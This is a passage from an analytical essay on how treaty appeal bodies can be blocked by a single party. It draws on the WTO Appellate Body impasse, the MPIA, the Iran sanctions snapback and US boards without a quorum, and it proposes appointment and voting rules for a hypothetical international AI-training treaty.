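At the same meeting the United States, which was not a party to the EU–Indonesia steel case, complained that the panel in that case had misread the treaty on subsidies. It worried that the reading would encourage unfair competition. The European Union shared the worry and said it didn't expect later panels to rely on the finding. They may well be right. An appeal body exists to correct such errors, and without one a doubtful reading remains in the panel's report, where it doesn't bind later panels but hasn't been overruled either.

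Appealing to the blocked body can also keep a ban in place. Indonesia banned nickel ore exports from 2020 so that companies would smelt the ore at home. A panel ruled for the European Union in November 2022, but Indonesia appealed the next month to the appeal body, which could not hear the case, and the ban stayed in force. Since 2021, EU law has allowed the Union to retaliate on its own authority when a government appeals in this way and refuses arbitration. Governments that can't get a final ruling tend to start enforcing their own view of the law, which costs money in a trade dispute but could be much worse under a treaty that permits strikes on data centres.

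### Fewer cases and longer bargaining

Governments now bring fewer cases. Pahis counts 22 new disputes from 2020 to 2022, or about seven a year, compared with an average of 24 a year over the previous 25 years. The number rose to 10 in 2024 and 13 in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026), but the 2025 figure is still about half the old average.

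The void probably explains some of this fall, since few governments want to spend years winning a ruling that the loser can cancel. But the pandemic also disrupted trade and diplomacy in those years, and governments had other reasons to hold back. In 14 of the 22 new disputes, at least one side had not agreed to arbitrate appeals, so the complainant sued knowing the risk. Howse takes this as a sign that governments still trust panels. They may also sue because a ruling embarrasses the loser or gives the winner something to bargain with.

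Bargaining has become more important and can go on for a long time. A panel ruled for Taiwan against India's technology tariffs in April 2023. *Brazil takes helm at DSB as US maintains Appellate Body blockage* (Kanth, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the two sides had asked for a ninth postponement of the decision on whether to adopt the report. If Taiwan insists on adoption, India can appeal to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case, so both prefer to keep talking. China and Türkiye are doing the same over electric vehicles.

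A dispute between the Philippines and Thailand over cigarettes shows how little such talks may produce. The Philippines complained in 2008 and won in 2011, while the Appellate Body was still functioning. Two later panels found that Thailand had not complied. Thailand appealed both findings in 2019, and when the Philippines asked for permission to retaliate, Thailand replied that the appeals were still pending. An Australian ambassador then mediated for about 18 months. The main result came in June 2022, 14 years after the complaint, when the two governments signed an understanding that created a committee for further talks.

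The blockade's effect on compliance is harder to judge. A government can't disobey a ruling that never took effect, so the blockade hides defiance that would once have been visible. Defiance was also fairly common before the blockade. The agenda for the October 2026 meeting listed eight rulings that the losing governments had still not carried out. One, on Japanese steel, dates from 2001. In April the United States filed the 269th addendum to its status report on that ruling, again saying it would confer with Congress. At the same meeting, it pressed the European Union over the ruling on genetically modified crops that the US had won in 2006.

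### Arbitration among volunteers

Governments that wanted to keep an appeal got around the blockade by using a WTO rule that lets two parties send a dispute to arbitration if both agree. In April 2020 nineteen members, counting the European Union as one, announced the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Each promised to take any appeal in a dispute with another participant to arbitrators instead of the Appellate Body. Governments make this promise before they know which cases they will lose. Pahis points out that this timing is essential, because once a panel has ruled, the loser has every reason to keep the option of appealing to an Appellate Body that cannot hear the case.

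The procedure addresses several of the American complaints. Three arbitrators, drawn from a pool of ten, decide only points of law, and only those necessary to resolve the dispute. They aim to finish within 90 days and can limit the length of the proceedings to meet that target.

The first award came in December 2022, 74 days after Colombia appealed in a case about its duties on frozen chips from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. Howse thinks the arbitrators improved on the Appellate Body by reviving the anti-dumping provision that requires judges to respect national authorities' interpretations. The second award came in July 2025, according to a note by the law firm Aceris Law. It largely favoured the European Union in a dispute about Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad.

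The MPIA has produced only two awards in more than five years, but an arrangement of this kind also works when nobody uses it. In 2022, Mexico won a panel ruling against Costa Rica's restrictions on Mexican avocados. Both countries had joined the MPIA, and Costa Rica accepted the ruling without an appeal. In the five disputes from 2020 to 2022 where the parties had agreed to arbitrate appeals, under the MPIA or separately, the loser appealed only twice. Governments that sign such agreements may already be more willing to accept a loss, and five cases are too few to show whether the agreements made a difference.

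*Institutional innovation in response to backlash* (Pelc, 2024) studies how members are getting around the impasse. In an earlier draft, Pelc compared the trade measures that pairs of countries took against each other over time and found evidence that the MPIA increasingly deters such measures between its participants. That would be a considerable success for a stopgap, though it is hard to rule out that the countries that joined already had better relations.

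The arrangement has kept growing, and Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought it to 62 WTO members with 60.4 percent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). That count includes the European Union and each of its 27 member states separately. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists China, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom among the participants, but not the United States, India, Indonesia, South Korea, Türkiye or Russia.

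Those absences matter more than the headline figure suggests, because the promise binds a government only towards others that have made it. If participants have 60.4 percent of world trade and trade with insiders and outsiders in proportion to their size, about 36 percent of trade (0.604 squared) is between two participants. Participants can also still appeal to the blocked body in disputes with outsiders, as the European Union, China and Pakistan each did between 2020 and 2022. When the Union appealed in the Indonesian steel case, it said it had repeatedly asked Indonesia to accept the MPIA for that dispute.

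A country outside the arbitration pact will sometimes agree to arbitrate a single case if it gets something in return. By early 2022 Türkiye had lost a panel ruling to the European Union on medicines, and the Union had lost one to Türkiye on steel. Each could have stopped the ruling against it from taking effect by appealing to the blocked body, but they agreed not to. Türkiye instead appealed to arbitrators, who ruled against it within 90 days, and the Union accepted the steel ruling without appealing. Pahis notes that a complainant could create such an opportunity by deliberately breaking a rule and inviting a countersuit, though that could also start a trade war.

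Participants choose the MPIA's pool of arbitrators by consensus, so any one of them could try to hold up a new pool. So far none has, and an updated pool took over in June 2025. In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) expect the Appellate Body to remain unable to hear appeals for years and hope the MPIA will eventually cover every WTO member. They also warn that many ideas in the reform talks would weaken appeals.

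### What an AI treaty would share with the WTO

The MPIA works because trading nations are sometimes complainants and sometimes defendants. A government that agrees not to block rulings against it by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body gets the same commitment from other members when it wins. Only a few states could build the systems an AI treaty would forbid, so the United States and China would usually be the defendants, and most other members would only ever be complainants. The strongest states would therefore have little to gain from promising to arbitrate, and a voluntary arrangement would probably leave out the governments whose decisions matter most.

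Delay also does less harm in trade law than it would under an AI ban. Exporters who wait five years for a ruling lose money, and some go out of business, but a later agreement can still lower the tariff. WTO members had more than two years between the first vacancy and the point when too few judges remained to hear appeals, and trade continued afterwards. An AI court might never open if members had to choose its first judges by consensus, because one government could block the appointments.

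Any treaty court, whether or not it deals with trade, would have the same weakness in appointments if its judges served fixed terms and needed every member's consent. A government that disliked the court could disable it by withholding consent as the judges' terms expired. Some government would eventually dislike it, because a treaty court interprets rules that its members can seldom amend. The other members would be slow to abolish the veto, because each of them might want to use it one day.

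In trade disputes, an appeal that no judges can hear lets the accused government continue what it is already doing. Suppose the foreign state in the running example wins a ruling that its neighbour ended the ban on Class A without assessing the risk abroad. If an appeal suspends the ruling and there are no judges to hear it, the neighbour's developers can go on training. A state that loses a case about keeping the ban can also appeal, and so keep the ban in place.

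An automatic suspension of the decision to lift the ban would reverse this. If the suspension lasted "until the appeal is decided", a state that opposed Class A could challenge the decision, refuse to agree to any judges, and keep the ban in force indefinitely, however good the safety evidence. A suspension that expired on a fixed date would prevent that, but the ban could then end without a ruling if the bench was still empty on that date.

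## How to build an appeal body that one party cannot block

A government that can leave an appeal body without judges will be tempted to do so whenever it benefits from the deadlock. Suppose the certifying body has lifted the ban on Class A and refused to lift it for Class B. Both decisions are under appeal, and no judges can sit.

| Decision under appeal | If the appeal suspends it | If the appeal doesn't suspend it |
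|---|---|---|
| Lifting the ban on Class A | The ban stays in force indefinitely, so opponents of Class A gain from blocking | Training goes ahead without review, so supporters of Class A gain |
| Refusing to lift the ban on Class B | The ban stays, because suspending a refusal permits nothing, so opponents of Class B gain | The ban stays and nobody reviews the refusal, so opponents of Class B gain |

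In three of the four cases, deadlock helps people who want the ban to continue. A treaty could let the developer of Class B train systems while its appeal is pending, but then a state that favoured Class B could stop the judges from sitting and make the permission permanent. Because changing the default only changes who is tempted to block, drafters also need rules that keep the judges sitting.

### Filling the seats

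Judges of the International Court of Justice serve nine-year terms, but under its Statute they stay on until they are replaced. If the WTO's appeal judges had served under the same rule, the United States, by blocking new appointments, would have kept in office the judges it was complaining about. The drawback is that a state can keep judges it likes by blocking their successors.

The Court has hardly needed this rule, because voting fills its seats. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council vote separately, a candidate needs an absolute majority in each, and no permanent member has a veto. Britain lost its seat in 2017 and Russia in 2023. Majority voting is the main reason the Court has always had the nine judges it needs to sit.

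Another option is to let an outsider appoint the judges. If the parties to a WTO case can't agree on a panel within 20 days, either may ask the WTO's Director-General to appoint the panelists. This is one reason panels kept working after the Appellate Body stopped. But WTO members pick the Director-General by consensus, so one member can block the choice. In October 2020 the United States refused to accept Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, and the post stayed empty until March 2021, after a new US administration dropped the objection.

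In arbitration under the law of the sea convention, the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea makes any appointments the parties fail to make. In the Philippines' case against China, which began in January 2013, the president, Shunji Yanai, named China's arbitrator and the three neutral members, and the tribunal was complete within about five months. China later attacked the tribunal's legitimacy, partly because Yanai was Japanese and Japan has an island dispute with China. A treaty can reduce this problem by barring citizens of interested states from making appointments and by naming substitute appointers. If each of three possible appointers had an independent 10 percent chance of being unavailable, the chance that all three would be unavailable is one in a thousand.

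The outsider must also be able to fill every seat. The 1947 peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania sent disputes to commissions of three, with one member from each side and a third whom the UN Secretary-General could choose if the sides couldn't agree on one. The three governments refused to name their own members. In 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that this broke the treaties. But it also advised that the Secretary-General couldn't appoint anyone until both sides had named a member, so the commissions never sat.

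North America has tried both a weak appointment rule and a stronger one. In 2000 Mexico asked for a panel under NAFTA, its trade agreement with the United States and Canada, to hear its complaint about sugar. The United States held up the appointments, and the panel never formed. The USMCA, which replaced NAFTA in 2020, keeps the list of possible panellists valid until the governments agree on a new one, and fills seats by lot if a government won't take part. Panels have since ruled against all three members. But the United States went years without implementing one of those rulings, on cars, so better appointment rules don't guarantee compliance.

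### Voting and fallback arbitration

If consensus fails, members can vote. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the conference of member states seeks consensus for 24 hours and then decides by a two-thirds majority. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a Security Council inquiry into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Britain took the question to the convention's members, who voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the convention's own agency identify the attackers. Russia voted against the decision but stayed in the treaty. In 2020 the agency's investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks.

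A minority can block a decision by staying away if the body cannot meet without it. The UN Security Council avoids this by counting votes in favour, without a separate rule on attendance. The Soviet Union began a boycott in January 1950 because the Council would not seat communist China, and its delegate did not return until August. In June the Council recommended military help for South Korea, which the Soviet delegate could have vetoed if he had been there.

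Governments can also agree in advance on a substitute court, as those that chose to join the WTO's arbitration arrangement did. Under the law of the sea convention, most disputes go to compulsory arbitration if the two states have accepted different courts, or none. The Netherlands used this route after Russia seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship, in 2013. Russia refused to take part and lost in 2015. In 2019 it agreed to pay €2.7 million, about half of what the arbitrators had ordered. A substitute court can therefore secure some payment from a powerful state that ignores the hearing, at least when the sum is small.

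### How the Iran snapback works

Under a reversed veto, a measure returns unless a body votes to stop it. The best-known example is the "snapback" in Security Council resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reports that the Council adopted the resolution unanimously, which means Russia and China voted for a mechanism that would get round their own vetoes.

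Any participant in the agreement could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution *continuing* the sanctions relief. If it adopted none, the old sanctions returned automatically (UN News, 2025). Russia can normally veto new sanctions on Iran, but to stop these from returning it would have needed a resolution that the United States, Britain or France could veto.

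A dispute over who could use this power arose in August 2020, when the United States, which had left the agreement in 2018, tried to trigger the snapback. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected, most of them because the United States was no longer a participant. The Council's president took no action, and the sanctions did not return in practice.

France, Germany and Britain gave notice on August 28, 2025. They offered to delay the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to nuclear inspectors and addressed its stock of highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. On September 19 the Council voted on a resolution to continue sanctions relief. Four members voted for it, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt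 Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same vote a week later, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned on the evening of September 27.

Russia and China maintain that they did not. Russia called the three European governments "chronic violators" of the agreement and argued that they had therefore lost the right to invoke it. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notice from a participant that believed another was in serious breach. Russia and China also argue that the sanctions ended permanently on October 18, 2025, when resolution 2231 was originally due to expire. The resolution did not assign any court to settle the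 dispute.

### Sanctions without a monitor

The sanctions returned automatically, but the people who monitor them could not start work without fresh agreement. A committee of Council members supervises the sanctions and decides by consensus. According to *Iran* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, the committee held no meetings in its first nine months. Russia and China blocked the eight experts the UN proposed to look for violations and the changes the United States proposed to the sanctions list. They also blocked the committee's reports. The committee did let through 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze. Russia and China wrote each time that they did not recognise the committee, but they evidently didn't object to the exemptions.

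The dispute spread to committees that had nothing to do with Iran, because Council members treat the chairs of all their committees as a package and Russia and China refused any package that included the Iran committee. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) found that no committee had a chair halfway through the year, the longest such gap since records of these decisions began in 1979. Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that members still had not reached an agreement in August, eight months into the deadlock.

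Under a 2023 rule, if members haven't agreed on committee chairs by January, the Council's president that month takes over the chairs' duties. The presidency rotates monthly, and later presidents carry on the duties by informal understanding. But the presidents did only urgent work, because they were busy and because some members thought that if the committees ran normally, nobody would feel pressure to settle the dispute. When China was president in May, it declined to circulate the report on Iran, which had to wait until Colombia took over in June. Security Council Report suggests that a vice-chair who remains on the Council could step in, or that members could allocate the chairs by alphabetical order, regional rotation or lot.

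Western members could get Iran discussed because the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes. In March 2026 they put it on the agenda by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. On September 17, a US resolution to extend the experts' mandate for a year got the same vote but failed because Russia and China vetoed it. The United States said it would now concentrate on getting a chair appointed and updating the sanctions list (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). By October it was also seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). Eleven governments had set up a similar team for North Korea after Russia vetoed an extension of the UN experts' mandate there in 2024.

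The snapback still achieved more than an ordinary vote could have. The sanctions remain in effect, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), and governments that want to enforce them have a legal basis. But two of Iran's most important partners say they aren't bound, and no UN experts are there to report what those partners do. The drafters made sure a veto couldn't stop the sanctions from returning, but they didn't extend that protection to the monitors.

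### American boards without a quorum

Domestic bodies can stop working in the same way. The US Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees whom the government has dismissed or demoted. It has three seats and needs two members to decide a case. In January 2017 it had one member left, Mark Robbins, and the Senate did not confirm enough replacements. He kept reading files and recording his votes until he had to leave in early 2019, but without a second member the votes had no effect. The board regained its quorum in March 2022, with about 3,800 cases waiting.

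The statute limited what an agency could gain from the delay, so employees had some protection. The board's administrative judges still issued initial rulings. If an employee won, the agency usually had to reinstate her, or at least pay her, while its appeal was pending. If she lost, she could bypass the board and go to a federal appeals court. An employee who alleged discrimination could also take the case to a trial court after 120 days without a decision. Few international treaties protect parties this well when an appeal body has no members.

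The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between unions and employers, needs three of its five members to decide cases. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Gwynne Wilcox, which left two. Lower courts reinstated her twice, but higher courts removed her each time, so the board lacked a quorum, except for brief periods, until the Senate confirmed two new members in December. Until then, an employer that lost a union election could refuse to bargain, knowing that the board could not order it to.

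The Supreme Court's ruling on the Federal Trade Commission has since made such dismissals easier. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court overruled a 1935 precedent, six to three, on June 29, 2026. It reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it enforces a law against private parties, and that the President must control such power. This reasoning would probably apply to an AI appeals board that could keep a developer's systems banned. On the same day, the Court let the Federal Reserve's governors keep their protection from dismissal because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI board would not have. It left open what happens to specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court.

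Congress can still require a quorum or a large majority. The Congressional Research Service notes that such rules could stop a president or party from controlling an agency completely, but may also make it slow or unable to act. If an appeals board had a high quorum, a president could block it by dismissing members until too few remained, either to let the ban on Class A end without review or to keep Class B banned.

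Sending these appeals straight to a federal court would be safer, because the President cannot dismiss its judges. If Congress preferred a specialist board, it could let any party move its case to a court once the board had lacked a quorum for, say, 30 days.

### Does the veto buy membership?

Powerful states may join a treaty only because they can block decisions made under it. At the 1945 San Francisco conference that founded the United Nations, smaller countries tried to weaken the veto. The American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to admit that they had torn up the Charter, and he tore up his own copy. The great powers kept their veto, and none of them has ever left the organisation.

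The usual contrast is the League of Nations, whose rules did not count the votes of the parties to a dispute. In February 1933, Japan therefore could not stop the Assembly from adopting a report that criticized its occupation of Manchuria. The vote was 42 to 1, with Japan against. Japan's delegates walked out, and its government gave notice of withdrawal from the League the next month.

The American blockade of the WTO can be read the same way. In 2018 President Trump threatened to leave the organisation if it didn't "shape up". If the United States had been unable to stop the appointment of judges, it might have left, which would have hurt the other members far more than losing the appeal process. Howse therefore proposes an appeal tribunal from which the United States could opt out, accepting its jurisdiction case by case or excluding national security disputes. He expects its rulings would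 still have influence, much as International Court of Justice rulings do in countries that haven't accepted that court's jurisdiction.

An opt-out would be worth much less under an AI treaty, because the states most likely to use it are those whose systems matter most. But the argument about membership is also stronger for an AI treaty. Suppose the treaty is useless unless both the United States and China join, and each would independently join with probability 60 percent if it could block appeals and 40 percent if it could not. Removing the power to block would then reduce the chance that both join from 36 to 16 percent. To justify that, the treaty would have to be worth 2.25 times as much without the power to block as with it, and better appeals alone seem unlikely to add that much.

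Those percentages are invented, and states don't always leave when they lose. Russia stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention after losing the 2018 vote, and it voted for the snapback in 2015. A government is probably more willing to give up a veto that covers a narrow subject in an otherwise valuable agreement. That suggests letting the great powers keep their vetoes over policy and asking them to give up only the power to stop judges from sitting.

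### An appeal body for an AI council

MIRI's draft treaty has no appeal body. In the website version, which has a larger council, six of the 15 member governments could prevent any vote by staying away, and an emergency tightening of the training limit would then lapse. They could also leave the Director-General's post empty when a term ended, because *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't let the holder stay on until a successor arrives. Medium-sized training runs would be approved by default if the agency were in too much disarray to respond.

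Most of this is easy to repair. The council could count votes in favour instead of attendance, the Director-General could serve until replaced, and a failure to answer could count as a refusal. For a separate appeal body, the treaty could name the first seven judges in an annex, so that the body exists from the start, and let each stay until a successor takes over. Members would fill a vacancy by a two-thirds vote. If they didn't do so within 60 days, an outside appointer would choose the judge, and the treaty would name two substitutes in case the appointer was unavailable. Members should vote on each seat separately, so that a dispute over one doesn't leave the others empty. Judges would also need pay that no government can cut off, for instance from a fund that members fill in advance.

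With a council of only the United States and China, voting can't break a deadlock. A useful precedent is the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two governments set up in The Hague in 1981 after the hostage crisis. Each government names three of the nine judges, those six choose the other three, and an outside appointing authority fills any seat they leave empty. In 1984 two Iranian judges assaulted a Swedish colleague, and proceedings stopped for several months. The tribunal still resolved nearly 4,000 claims, mostly by private parties. It paid successful Americans from an account that started with $1 billion of Iran's frozen money, so it didn't need Iran's cooperation for each payment. Washington and Beijing could copy the method of appointing judges, but they would have no equivalent of the frozen money unless each first placed some of its AI chips under the other's control.

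For both governments to accept the appeal body, its judges would need a narrow task. They might decide only whether the council had followed the treaty's conditions when it lifted or kept the ban, and send a faulty decision back to the council. Either government could still veto the new decision, but one that had lost the appeal would have to do so openly, after neutral judges had explained what was wrong with the old decision.

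A reversed veto could also apply after a ban is lifted. If the council permitted Class A, any of several named states could later give notice of new evidence that it is dangerous, and the ban would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep the permission. Iran's case suggests three additions: a list of who may give notice, judges who can rule within those 30 days on whether a notice is valid, and inspectors whose mandate and staff return along with the ban. Even then, the reversed veto would work only for systems on computers that inspectors can reach. It would also let one nervous state end a useful permission, so a state giving notice should have to publish its evidence, or show it to the judges if it is secret.

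If every safeguard fails and nobody can hear the appeal, the treaty could require the outcome to go against whoever caused the vacancy. If the foreign state in the running example appealed against the decision on Class A and then obstructed the appointment of judges, the suspension would end, but if the state defending the decision obstructed them, the suspension would continue until judges could sit. Arbitration rules already work a little like this, since a party that won't choose an arbitrator loses its say in the choice. The rule would be easy to apply to a government that objects openly, as the United States has done at the WTO, but much harder to apply to one that asks a friendly government to object on its behalf.
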